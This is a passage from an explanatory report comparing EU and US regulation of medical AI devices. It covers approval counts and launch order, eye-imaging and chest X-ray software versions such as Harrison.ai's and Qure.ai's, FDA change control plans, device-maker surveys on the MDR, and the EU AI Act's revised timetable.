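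Antonissen and colleagues attribute the European decline partly to the MDR and partly to a saturated market that had put off investors. Saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since radiology also dominates the American list, which kept growing. But the drop probably exaggerates the lasting effect of the MDR. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017, so vendors had time to hurry products through under the old directive, and some of the 2020 products may have come early. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* reports that the register used in the study, which relies on information from vendors, had 222 products by August 2024. Part of the increase over the study's count reflects the study's stricter criteria, but some of it is probably real growth.

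Foreign companies have meanwhile gained a larger share of the FDA's authorisations for medical AI. They made 43% of the devices authorised between 2015 and early 2020, according to Muehlematter and colleagues. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that they obtained 97 of the 168 clearances for machine-learning devices in 2024, or 58%. French companies had 8 devices on the earlier list, which covers more than five years, and 16 clearances in 2024. European vendors may be turning to the FDA because of the MDR, but growth in the AI industry outside the United States could also explain the increase. The next four countries after France were China, South Korea, Israel and Japan, which are not in the EU.

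Nobody appears to have repeated the matched comparison of launch dates for products first sold under the MDR. Apart from vendor surveys, the evidence for a reversal in launch order therefore consists of totals, which are consistent with a reversal but do not track individual products across markets.

Intensive care is a partial exception. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) identified 36 AI devices for intensive care units, such as software that predicts sepsis or a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Of these, 21 were available only in the United States, 9 only in the EU and 6 in both. One product, Visensia, which combines several vital signs into a single warning score, reached the US market in 2008 and the EU in 2010. The paper found no further authorisations until 2018 in the US and 2021 in the EU.

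The American lead began while Europe still had its lighter directive, the opposite of what we would expect if vendors favored the market with looser rules. Freyer and colleagues attribute the difference in numbers mainly to Europe's later start. In 2022 and 2023, after the MDR began to apply, the EU matched the American yearly count, though the numbers were small.

The figure of 21 also overstates the difference between the two markets. It includes two entries for one company's monitoring software, the CLEWICU System, and one for a second version of the Swoop portable MRI scanner, although another entry lists Swoop as sold in both regions.

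Two of the nine EU-only devices, aiOS and MonaOS, mainly help hospitals run other AI tools or manage records, and American law does not treat purely administrative software as a medical device. A third, the ECG reader PMcardio, has an FDA breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. That leaves six products that might be absent from the United States because their vendors are unwilling to go through FDA review.

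### Eye imaging, the strongest case for arbitrage

Approvals are much more lopsided for software that reads images of the eye. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 such products from 28 manufacturers. Most look for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The EU had approved 35 of them, Australia 8 and the United States 3, and none had approval in all three.

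The vendors' home markets do not explain this pattern. The American company Digital Diagnostics got a CE mark for IDx-DR, now sold in the United States as LumineticsCore, in 2013 and FDA authorisation in 2018. Another American company, Eyenuk, got a CE mark for EyeArt in 2015 and FDA clearance in 2020. Both companies had European approval five years before they had it at home. Two more American companies, Verily and iHealthScreen, had European approval for retinal screening software but no US authorisation when Ong and colleagues did their search. The only product with US authorisation alone, AEYE-DS, came from the Israeli company AEYE Health.

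Different evidence requirements are a plausible reason. All three FDA-authorised products went through prospective trials at several centres, in which researchers recruit patients and then test the software on them. Several products gained approval under the MDR with retrospective studies, which use images that clinics have already collected. The FDA also specifies which cameras customers may use with each of the three products and requires new validation for each additional camera. Ong and colleagues found no such restriction in Europe or Australia.

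Payment could also explain the gap. Ong and colleagues point out that vendors in the United States have to secure payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and that this is difficult in a system that pays doctors for each service. The EU contains many health systems with different ways of paying. The researchers suspect such market factors matter more than the rules, because the FDA's breakthrough programme, created to speed up access, has done little to close the gap.

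That last argument is not very strong. The breakthrough programme offers vendors faster review and more contact with the regulator, but they still have to pay for a prospective trial. A comparison with stroke software also suggests that the trials deterred vendors. After the FDA authorised Viz.ai's stroke alert in 2018, another 30 products followed it through 510(k) in about four years. IDx-DR opened the same route for retinal screening, also in 2018, but only two products took it in the following six years, each with its own prospective trial. Payment may have deterred vendors too, and the counts alone cannot separate the two influences.

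Europe's lead is longer when the FDA demands more evidence. It was about four months for the typical AI device, which cleared 510(k) without a large trial, and five years for the two retinal products. Heart devices without AI show similarly long gaps. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) covers 10 heart treatments involving 27 newly CE-marked devices. European authorisation came three to seven years before American authorisation, and only 7 of the 27 devices had FDA approval. This pattern fits arbitrage better than the overall counts do, because neither home markets nor company size would make the lead longer for products that need a trial.

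However, a vendor may spend part of a long lead developing its product rather than waiting with a finished one. Ong and colleagues found that only 27% of the studies of these products reported which software version they had tested. The IDx-DR that went on sale in Europe in 2013 may have differed considerably from the one the FDA reviewed, in which case part of the five years was spent on development.

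### Australia, Britain, China and Japan

Some smaller markets make entry easy for products that already have approval elsewhere. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, compared Australia's official list of AI devices with the FDA's as of January 2026. Of 125 Australian listings, 71 matched a product on the FDA list. The FDA listed 56 of these first, and Australia listed 15 first.

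Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, can accept evidence that the FDA or a European body has approved a device. A vendor using this route needs the foreign approval first, so Australia will tend to come later, however light its own requirements are. Australia's small market also encourages vendors to seek approval elsewhere first. Even Australian companies had 25 listings with the FDA and 12 at home, although the FDA's count is inflated because it often lists new versions separately.

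Britain also accepts the CE mark. All 11 eye-imaging products that Ong and colleagues found on the British register had EU approval as well.

China has no comparable shortcut, and few products are approved both there and in the United States. *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* counts seven, which usually received American approval 8 to 14 months earlier. According to *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, China's regulator approved its first AI device in 2020 and had approved 59 by mid-2023, all in its highest risk class. Vendors may have sought American approval first because the rules there were lighter. The order could also reflect the absence of any AI device approvals in China before 2020, and seven products are weak evidence for either explanation.

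The dates available for Japan are for conventional devices. *Approval Lag for Ablation Catheters* compares approvals of the thin tubes doctors use to treat irregular heartbeats. The EU was generally first, with longer delays in the United States and Japan. One model, the Celsius Thermocool, reached Europe in July 1998, the United States in November 2004 and Japan in September 2009.

The table shows the four AI comparisons. Their shares cannot be compared directly because Rowe and colleagues started from the Australian list and did not count products that were only on the American one.

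| Comparison | Products | In both markets | First approval of shared products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlematter and colleagues: all AI devices, US and Europe, 2015 to early 2020 | 338 | 124 (37%) | Europe 80, US 44 |
| Freyer and colleagues: intensive care, US and EU | 36 | 6 (17%) | No count |
| Ong and colleagues: eye imaging, US and EU | 36 | 2 (6%) | EU 2, US 0 |
| Rowe and colleagues: Australian listings with a match in the US | 125 | 71 (57%) | US 56, Australia 15 |

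### What approval lists leave out

Every comparison of European and American approvals relies on weaker records for Europe. Muehlematter and colleagues expected a fuller public version of EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, in 2022. In July 2025, Freyer and colleagues still could not search it directly for AI devices, because it lacked comprehensive information on the products and their intended uses. Ong and colleagues note that makers of class I devices did not yet have to register there. Some higher-risk products were also missing. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a review of 14 class IIb products on sale in Europe, records no EUDAMED entry for Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise CXR.

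Researchers fill the gap with other sources. Muehlematter and colleagues found 91% of their American products in device databases but only 63% of their European ones, and found the rest through news archives and company websites. Freyer and colleagues started with the American list, checked whether each product was also sold in the EU, and then searched the scientific literature and Google for products sold only there. This method tends to miss small European products with no English-language publicity, and can overlook the European approval of an American product. Both errors make the United States look further ahead than it is, so a true count for intensive care would probably be less lopsided than 21 to 9.

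American records also have gaps. The FDA describes its AI list as neither exhaustive nor comprehensive. Muehlematter and colleagues missed a snoring-analysis program called SnoreSounds in their FDA search because the agency's summary did not mention its neural networks, and they found it only through a news database. The FDA compiles its list from review decisions, so the list omits software exempt from premarket review. A low-risk European product that is missing from the list may therefore still be legally on sale in the United States.

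Entries on the two lists also represent different things. The FDA adds an entry for each decision, so a new version can appear as a new device, while one Australian entry may cover several models. When Rowe and colleagues merged repeat listings of the same product, the American total fell from 1,357 to 1,063 and the Australian total from 125 to 123. If the same ratio held for the FDA's 1,614 entries in September 2026, they would represent about 1,260 products.

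Matching products by name can cause errors. The retinal program that began as the Iowa Detection Program became IDx-DR and then LumineticsCore. A researcher who matched by name alone could count it as two products, each confined to one market, and wrongly report fragmentation. They could also count software with different authorised uses as one product because it shares a name, as with Annalise Enterprise. Rowe and colleagues dealt with renaming by having two people independently match products by manufacturer and intended use.

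These lists rarely show when a product has left a market. Antonissen and colleagues excluded products that vendors had discontinued before March 2023. Of the 100 products in a 2020 sample they used for comparison, 13 had since been discontinued or had dropped off the register. A product that a vendor pulled from Europe because of the MDR would therefore look the same in a later list as one that never entered the European market. The lists also record approvals rather than sales, and a vendor with a CE mark may have customers in only one country.

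Despite these gaps, the order of approval is fairly reliable for a product found in both markets, because it requires only two dates, and Muehlematter and colleagues dropped devices whose European date they could not establish. A claim that a product is absent from Europe is much less reliable, since it depends on a search of incomplete records. A claim that a product is absent from the United States falls in between, because the records there are good but the product may not need approval.

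### Safety alerts after an early European launch

If vendors launch first in Europe because the evidence requirements are lighter, devices launched there first might be less safe. No one has tested this for AI, but *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) tested it for conventional devices. The study followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that gained a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, 129 after Europe did and 77 before.

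Regulators or manufacturers issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices that Europe approved first (27%) and 11 of the 77 that the United States approved first (14%). After adjusting for time, device type, regulatory route and company size, Hwang and colleagues found that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 6.2, which makes the direction of the effect fairly clear but leaves its size uncertain.

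The 232 devices include 103 that the FDA never approved, which complicates the comparison. A company whose device ran into trouble in Europe might well have given up on an American launch, so the safety problem could have caused the absence. Hwang and colleagues included a separate term for Europe-only devices in their model, which should remove some of this effect. Another bias would weaken their finding, because all 77 devices approved first in the United States were sold in both markets, where two sets of authorities could issue alerts. Those devices still had fewer alerts.

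The researchers attribute this to timing. In a passage quoted in Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), they write that products that entered the market earlier in their development were more likely to increase the risk of harm. On this account, the lighter rules let vendors sell devices before they had finished learning about them. That supports the arbitrage reading for conventional devices, but it doesn't show how many vendors did this deliberately.

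Vendors may have earned less from launching early in Europe than the approval dates suggest. Hwang told the cardiology news site TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for the results of American trials before recommending such devices. They often had little other evidence, since Hwang and colleagues found published results from the main trial for only 37 of the 75 devices that they classed as major innovations.

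Earlier research had not settled the question. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review from 2012, found one study of recalls in the EU and one direct comparison with the United States. The comparison was a consulting firm's report that an American industry association had paid for. In the recall study, researchers asked the makers of 192 devices for basic facts, such as which body had approved the device, and only four makers supplied them.

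Hwang's result applies only partly to AI. All the devices in the study came to market under the old directive, and most AI carries less risk than a heart implant. Vendors can also correct software remotely, whereas replacing a faulty implant may require another operation. But a missed finding on a scan is harder to trace to the software than a broken implant is to its maker, so AI that performs poorly may never trigger an alert. A low recall rate for AI launched first in Europe would therefore be weak evidence that the early launch did no harm.

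## Product comparisons: one medical algorithm sold for different uses

A product can appear on a country's approval list even if its maker has removed most of its functions there. To find such differences, researchers have to compare what each regulator authorised the product to do.

Hillis and colleagues made this comparison for chest X-ray software from Harrison.ai (then called Annalise.ai), Qure.ai and the South Korean company Lunit. Each company has an algorithm that looks for many abnormalities, or findings, on one image. The table gives the counts as published in March 2024.

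| Company | Findings in the CE-marked version | Findings cleared by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Annalise.ai | 124 | 5 |
| Lunit | 10 | 2 |
| Qure.ai | 15 | 1 |

The versions also differed in what they showed the radiologist. When Lunit's software detected fluid around the lungs, the European version laid a heat map over the affected area. The American version put a pink dot beside the case in the radiologist's list and left the image unmarked. Annalise.ai's products differed in the same way. Hillis and colleagues conclude that a maker can usually get broad features approved with less effort under the MDR than through the FDA.

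They chose the three products to illustrate that point, so the table cannot show how common such large gaps are. Software that looks for many findings also has the most uses that one market might not authorise. Viz.ai's stroke alert, which does one job, is authorised in both markets, according to the same article. A fairer test would compare the authorised uses of a random sample of devices sold on both sides of the Atlantic.

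Hillis and colleagues took the counts from the makers' websites. Companies like to advertise a high number, and they decide what counts as a separate finding. Harrison.ai, for instance, counts a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and a tension pneumothorax, its most dangerous form, as two findings. Websites have some legal weight in Europe. *How AI should be used in radiology* explains that the MDR defines a device's intended purpose partly by what the manufacturer states in promotional and sales material. But a website does not prove that a notified body examined the evidence for all 124 findings.

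As part of its campaign for lighter rules, Harrison.ai sent the FDA a petition that included a chart of the gap between American and European software. AuntMinnie credits the chart to the radiologist Keith Dreyer, who also co-authored the 2024 article. That does not make the article's counts wrong, but the article and the petition are not independent evidence.

### The American versions since then

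The figure for Qure.ai was already out of date when it was published. In August 2023 the FDA had cleared the company's software for flagging two findings, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. In January 2026 the FDA cleared qXR-Detect, which highlights suspicious regions on the image and assigns each to one of six categories, such as lung or bone.

*Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* reports that the company, by its own count, then had 26 cleared indications in the United States and more than 65 in Europe. These totals include CT scans, so they cannot be compared with the earlier figures of 15 and 1. They also count each of the six categories as one indication, although "lung" covers many diseases and one category is "other". Qure.ai's American product has clearly grown, but the totals do not reliably measure the remaining gap with Europe.

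Harrison.ai's American chest X-ray software has changed much less. The FDA summary from April 2025 lists the same five findings the company had announced earlier: fluid around the lungs, air in the abdominal cavity, collapsed bones in the spine, and the two kinds of pneumothorax. *annalise.ai launches the most comprehensive radiology triage suite*, which announced the American package, gave a total of 12 findings, five on chest X-rays and seven on brain scans. The company's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* gives 13. The FDA cleared a stroke finding on brain scans in March 2026, which would account for the extra one and leave the chest X-ray total at five. Outside the United States, Harrison.ai still promotes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings.

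### How 124 findings become five

The vendor first chooses what to claim. Harrison.ai told the FDA that its software would help hospitals decide which X-rays to read first. The FDA summary therefore states that the device "is not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". Doctors are also not supposed to use its results to rule out a finding or as the sole basis for a decision. By contrast, the British register kept by the Royal College of Radiologists describes software that "identifies suspected findings" for clinicians who interpret chest X-rays.

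The same sentence about directing attention appears in the summaries for the company's brain-scan software, both in FDA (2023) and in the FDA clearance of the stroke finding three years later. The wording is standard for this type of device and isn't specific to chest X-rays.

Next, the vendor has to match its claim to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Harrison.ai used Infervision's product as the predicate for its brain-scan software, and the stated uses differed only in the conditions covered. For qXR-Detect, Qure.ai used Chest-CAD, from Imagen Technologies, and the two descriptions of intended use are almost word for word the same. Chest-CAD sorts suspicious regions into seven categories. Qure.ai uses the same ones but combines the heart with the neighbouring structures in the middle of the chest. The older device thus appears to have shaped what Qure.ai's software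 tells American doctors.

An FDA product code can set a performance threshold. Four of Harrison.ai's five chest findings fall under the code that requires an area under the curve above 0.95, and each finding has to pass separately. A model that looks for 124 findings will be better at some than at others, and those that score 0.95 or lower cannot be cleared under this code. Hillis and colleagues point out that many other codes have no minimum. In qXR-Detect's tests, four of the six categories scored below 0.95, and bone scored lowest at 0.879. The FDA cleared qXR-Detect because software that marks images has to pass a different kind of test.

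For that test, Qure.ai had 18 doctors read 301 X-rays twice, once with the software and once without it, at least 28 days apart, for a total of more than 10,000 readings. The FDA summary reports a score that rises with marks in the right place and falls with marks where nothing is wrong. The doctors' average rose from 0.689 without the software to 0.751 with it, and their false marks fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image. Triage software does not need a study like this, since it only changes the order in which doctors look at the images. A model that scores 0.89 for a finding could therefore fail as triage software and still succeed as the more expensive product.

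Evidence for triage software also has to cover each finding. Harrison.ai's first American clearance, in February 2022, covered only pneumothorax, and the FDA cleared its spinal fracture finding separately in 2023. The combined device of 2025 reused test images from three earlier submissions. At least two American radiologists had labelled each of the 3,252 cases, an average of 650 per finding. At that rate, 124 findings would take about 80,000 cases. The actual number would be lower because one X-ray can serve for several findings, but cases of rare conditions would be hard to collect.

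Europe has no predicates or fixed thresholds. All medical AI software there shares one code, which only determines which notified bodies may assess it. An additional finding requires more clinical evidence but does not have to fit an existing device type.

Harrison.ai wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, which it calls costly and often unlike real practice. Its petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse, because they look at the images themselves. According to Carey, the FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the doctor reads the scan. In breast screening, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right. This objection is strong for suspected cancer but weaker for a pneumothorax, which a radiologist can often confirm on the same image.

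Even under the petition's proposal, Harrison.ai could not have turned its flags into overlays straight away. A company with a triage clearance would have been exempt only for further triage products. To be exempt for software that marks or diagnoses, it would first have needed at least one clearance in that group. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* lists these kinds of software as separate device types with their own codes.

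### Regional version or arbitrage

Harrison.ai's American and European products are regional versions, since they differ in authorised use and the company describes the American one as made for that market. It is harder to tell whether it made narrower claims to avoid a heavier regulatory burden.

Some evidence supports this. In 2020, two years before Harrison.ai's first clearance for triage software, the FDA opened the 510(k) route to several kinds of image-marking software. The company could therefore have taken a more demanding route, at least for some findings, but it chose triage. Other vendors made similar choices. When Harrison.ai reached five findings, it said that no other company had more for chest X-ray triage in the United States. If vendors with different models and business plans all made narrow claims, the rules are a more likely cause than any one company's strategy.

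Vendors could have made the same choice for other reasons. Urgent cases are an obvious place to start selling, because a hospital can see the benefit of a faster reading. Harrison.ai reports that it has a Medicare add-on payment for new technology, and such payments can favour one use over another regardless of what the regulator requires. Qure.ai flagged urgent cases first and added marks about two and a half years later, so its narrow version looks like the first stage of a longer plan.

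Harrison.ai's American chest software still only flags cases, more than four years after its first clearance. The company has publicly argued for a route to the fuller product, so it evidently wants to sell one and considers the required evidence too expensive. This is arbitrage by claiming less, though the vendor does it reluctantly. It differs from launching early in a lenient country because the vendor accepts the strict regulator's authority and sells a more limited product in that regulator's market.

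The negotiations before clearance would show how much of the narrowing came from the FDA rather than the vendor. If a company asked for 30 findings and dropped 25 after FDA reviewers questioned its evidence, the regulator caused the reduction. If the company asked for only five from the start, even though its own tests showed that the other 25 worked well, it chose the lighter burden. If its tests showed that the other 25 worked poorly, the threshold kept weak functions off the market, as intended. Outsiders do not see the negotiations, so they cannot count how often each of these happens.

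Vendors' response to a rule change would also help show why they sell flag-only products. If the FDA stopped requiring reader studies for marking software and these vendors soon applied to add marks, the cost of the studies had probably deterred them. If few applied, the reason was probably customer demand or payment.

### Reading without a radiologist

The software described so far assists a radiologist, who still reads every image. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on X-rays without a radiologist's involvement when it rates them as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Oxipit estimates that this could automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting. Before a new hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays and reports to see how many it can identify as normal.

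ChestLink's European certificate is in class IIb, the same class as Harrison.ai's European chest X-ray software, which only assists clinicians. In the United States, ChestLink could not be classed as triage software if it reported X-rays as normal, because hospitals may not use triage software to rule anything out. Oxipit would have to find a suitable predicate device or ask the FDA to create a new device type.

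The FDA allows autonomous reading in some cases. The retinal software IDx-DR gives its result without a specialist interpreting the image, though its maker needed a de novo request and a prospective trial to get it authorized.

Oxipit planned to start in Europe and then seek FDA approval, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, which reported on the CE mark. In March 2026 the Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) agreed to buy Oxipit, and its chief executive spoke of continuing to sell in Europe while pursuing the approvals needed for other markets, which indicates that ChestLink still had no US authorisation that spring. In February, Oxipit (2026) had called ChestLink the world's only autonomous product for reporting healthy chest X-rays, so there is no American equivalent to compare it with.

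Oxipit's decision to launch first in Europe is weak evidence of arbitrage, because Europe is its home market. American radiologists also commonly earn a fee for each reading, which gives a practice less reason to buy software that does the reading for it. Sectra, a larger vendor, now owns the product and could pay for an American trial. If Sectra applies to the FDA soon, lack of money will look like a better explanation for the delay than the rules.

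Software that drafts whole radiology reports may provide a cleaner comparison, because one of its developers, Harrison.ai, is Australian and has its home market in neither the United States nor the EU. The company is seeking clearance for its report-writing model in both, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*. In late November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced faster FDA review for a drafting tool built on the company's models. The FDA had not cleared the tool, and a radiologist has to approve every report. If the tool reaches one of these markets first, or can write about fewer conditions in one of them, the company's nationality will not explain the difference.

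### Updates and version drift

Two versions that start with the same model can also become different after approval if the maker updates the American one under a change control plan agreed with the FDA. Qure.ai's plan for qXR-Detect allows two changes. The company may retrain the model on new X-rays from different parts of the United States, and it may replace the part that extracts features from the image with a newer design called a vision transformer. The plan does not allow new outputs or new uses. Before release, Qure.ai must test each new model against the original using criteria set in advance, and the new model must not perform worse in any of the six categories. The company must also lock the model so that it does not keep learning in use, and tell customers about the change.

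Any drift under this plan would therefore change the software's accuracy but not its functions. An American hospital's model might find more fractures than a German hospital's, even though both display the same kind of boxes. Researchers who compare only authorised uses would miss this difference. They would need to know which model version each hospital runs, but Ong and colleagues found that most studies of eye-imaging software did not report even the version they had tested.

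Qure.ai seems to prefer a single model. In its plan, the company says it will make each approved update "globally available to all end users", although this may mean only the users of the American product. If European users are included, Qure.ai can either release the update in the United States at once and let the versions diverge, or hold it back until a notified body has reviewed it for Europe. Waiting keeps the versions the same but gives up much of the benefit of advance approval.

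How often this choice arises depends on EU law. In 2024, the MDR had no counterpart to these plans. Under the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating when Hillis and colleagues wrote, a change that the provider planned in its first conformity assessment (the check before sale) does not count as a substantial modification. But this definition applies to duties under the Act and does not replace the MDR's own test for substantial changes. A maker could therefore plan an update well enough to avoid a new assessment under the AI Act and still need a notified body to review it as a change to a medical device.

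Few makers of chest X-ray software seem to be in this position so far. In February 2026 Qure.ai said qXR-Detect was the only marking software for chest X-rays with such a plan. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records no plan for Harrison.ai's brain-scan clearance the following month or for Qure.ai's 2023 triage software. Hillis and colleagues had suggested makers might skip the plan if submitting one proved too burdensome. They also thought makers might write broad, unspecific plans, because it is hard to know when applying which changes a model will need.

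When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it suggested that companies use change plans to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that the plans do not solve its main problem, the evidence needed for software with many findings. Qure.ai's plan partly supports that reply, since it lets the company improve the six categories but not add a seventh. If other vendors adopt similar plans, American hospitals could receive better models sooner than European hospitals but still have fewer functions.

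## What firms say: device-maker surveys and disclosures on the EU AI Act

Approval dates rarely show why a vendor launched in one market before another. Consultants, a trade association and researchers working for the European Commission have therefore asked device makers, mostly about the MDR. Companies have also begun describing how they respond to the EU's AI Act, and in a few cases outsiders can compare these accounts with the products.

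### Where device makers say they launch first

UCLA Biodesign, a medical technology centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed more than 100 senior executives with help from the consulting firm BCG. Their companies had registered 105 products between 2010 and 2021. *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, reports that 89% of companies said they would prioritise US approval in future. Of the companies with a CE-marked product, 23% planned to register in Japan and China before the EU. MedCity News, which puts the number of leaders surveyed at 104, reports that 52% would give European approval a lower priority.

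The survey came out in March 2022, less than a year after the MDR began to apply, so nearly all of the 105 registrations predated the MDR. The executives were mostly comparing their experience of the FDA with their expectations of the MDR. The survey also covered only successful registrations, which leaves out companies that gave up on a market, and the article gives no response rate. Of 73 chief executives and regulatory leaders, 55 named payment by insurers and health systems as the main barrier to innovation.

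Small companies criticised the MDR most strongly, according to MedCity News. Some executives at multinationals thought it might raise average product quality by keeping out underfunded new companies. They may be right, but large companies also benefit when a rule keeps out small competitors.

The most detailed figures come from *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* by MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers. In an online survey in April and early May 2024, MedTech Europe asked 138 manufacturers, 64 large and 74 small or medium-sized, where they preferred to seek first approval for a new device before and after the MDR applied.

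| First choice | Large, before | Large, after | Smaller, before | Smaller, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| United States | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Elsewhere | 12% | 14% | 9% | 15% |

MedTech Europe describes the fall in the share of companies preferring the EU as 33% among large companies and 19% among smaller ones, but these are percentage points. Nearly half of the large companies and a quarter of the smaller ones that had preferred the EU no longer did, which amounts to about 21 large companies and 14 smaller ones. The report also says that a majority of large manufacturers now choose the United States, but the share in its own figures is 44%, or about three more companies than still choose the EU.

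Makers of laboratory tests, which fall under a related regulation, answered similarly. The share naming the EU as their first choice fell from 85% to 45% among large companies and from 92% to 80% among smaller ones, although only 73 companies took part.

The methodology section gives no response rate, but MedTech Europe estimates that the device makers in its sample account for 35–40% of European sales. Of these companies, 93% had already moved at least some products to the MDR, and MedTech Europe warns that the answers do not represent manufacturers that had not started. Companies that had already given up on Europe would also have had little reason to respond, so the survey is better evidence on launch order than on withdrawal.

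It also covered both periods in one questionnaire, three years after the rules changed, so the "before" column is a recollection by people who had since been through an expensive transition. Respondents reported needing an average of 21.8 months to get technical documentation certified. The FDA's median review time for medical AI was 133 days, but the European figure covers all kinds of device and includes waiting before and after the review. Based on these figures, a vendor that wants revenue soon would start in the United States, even if it thought the American evidence requirements were stricter.

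### Lobbying and the 2025 reform proposal

MedTech Europe was campaigning for changes to the MDR when it ran the survey, and its respondents stood to gain from those changes. In the report, it asks for shorter certification times and lower costs. MedTech Europe (2025) answered the Commission's questionnaire on the regulations the following March, and its slides in the Commission's register of expert groups present the same launch preferences as a dramatic effect of the MDR.

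In December 2025 the Commission proposed amending both regulations. Among other changes, the proposal would end the fixed five-year life of certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews. MedTech Europe's survey estimated the fees for recertifying a quality system and one set of technical documentation at about €554,000, based on a small number of companies. The proposal shows that the Commission accepted part of the industry's case, but it does not independently confirm the survey's figures.

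Most of the cost that companies reported was their own staff time. They estimated that the work of obtaining the two certificates cost about €3.9 million, compared with €313,000 for the notified bodies' initial fees. A certificate can cover several products, and many companies could not estimate their later internal costs. If the figures are roughly right, a company cannot avoid most of the expense by finding a cheaper notified body, because it comes from preparing evidence and documents.

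The Commission has its own data from a study of device availability by Gesundheit Österreich, an Austrian public health institute. All 39 notified bodies answered the institute's first survey of them in spring 2023 (Gesundheit Österreich, 2025). The institute also surveys manufacturers, and it issued the questionnaire for a third round in January 2026 (Gesundheit Österreich, 2026). According to MedTech Europe, the institute's first manufacturer survey had more participants than MedTech Europe's own and included companies that had not yet signed with a notified body. That makes it a better guide to companies that were struggling to stay in the market. The notified bodies' figures are the most complete because every body answered, but they count applications and certificates, so they don't show where a device first went on sale.

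### Whether launches match the answers

Companies in MedTech Europe's survey recalled preferring the EU in 72% to 77% of cases before the MDR, which is somewhat higher than, but roughly in line with, approval records from that period. Of the 206 conventional devices in Hwang's study that were approved in both Europe and the US, 63% reached Europe first. PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation* also cites this figure. For AI devices approved in both markets by early 2020, the share was 65%. A company that preferred Europe could still have received its US approval first.

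The survey answers about the present differ, and there is no similar check on them. In the 2022 survey, 89% of companies gave priority to the United States. In MedTech Europe's survey two years later, only about a third of all device makers named the United States as their first choice, while about half still named the EU. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because a company can give priority to American approval and apply in Europe in the same month. The rest may come from which companies answered.

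Fewer new AI products for radiology entered the European market after 2020, while the FDA's list kept growing, which is consistent with the surveys. A stricter test would compare each company's survey answers with the dates of its next few approvals, but outsiders cannot do this because MedTech Europe keeps its respondents anonymous.

Companies have also continued to seek European certificates. Notified bodies had received 13,177 applications under the MDR by June 2023, and Al-Faruque (2024), in *Experts*, reports that applications and certificates increased over the following year. Many of these applications cover older products that need a new certificate to stay on sale. The totals indicate that manufacturers were not leaving Europe in large numbers, but they are weak evidence of where manufacturers first launch new products.

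Some survey summaries confuse launching later with not launching. The FDA Group's *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe's MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing* reports that about 40% of the companies surveyed have stopped bringing new products to the EU, but puts this under a heading about launching elsewhere first. The figure doesn't distinguish companies that will launch in the EU later, leaving European patients to wait, from those that have withdrawn. MedTech Europe's earlier survey, as described in Medtech Insight's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles*, found that half of companies were "deprioritizing" the EU as a launch market, which could mean delaying launches or abandoning them.

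Large companies changed their preference more than small ones in the 2024 survey, even though a fixed cost of compliance weighs most heavily on small companies. This may be because a small European manufacturer often has no American sales staff or hospital contacts, and so has no realistic alternative to starting at home. MedTech Europe makes a similar suggestion about small makers of laboratory tests. Large companies already sell in both markets and can change where they launch first at little cost.

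These launch percentages don't separate AI from other devices. The 2022 survey did ask about digital technology, and 64% of American respondents thought the FDA was managing the change well, while 34% of European respondents thought the same of their own authorities. AI makers may have shifted more than the average device maker, because many of them could self-certify their software under the old directive and now need a notified body, whereas implant makers needed one under both sets of rules.

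### The AI Act's timetable

The MDR surveys concern rules that already apply, but the strictest part of the AI Act, its duties for high-risk systems, does not apply yet. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, event logs and human oversight. They cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in many products that need an outside safety check, including medical devices.

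Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Some pages published in 2026 still give the old date, including the Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari).

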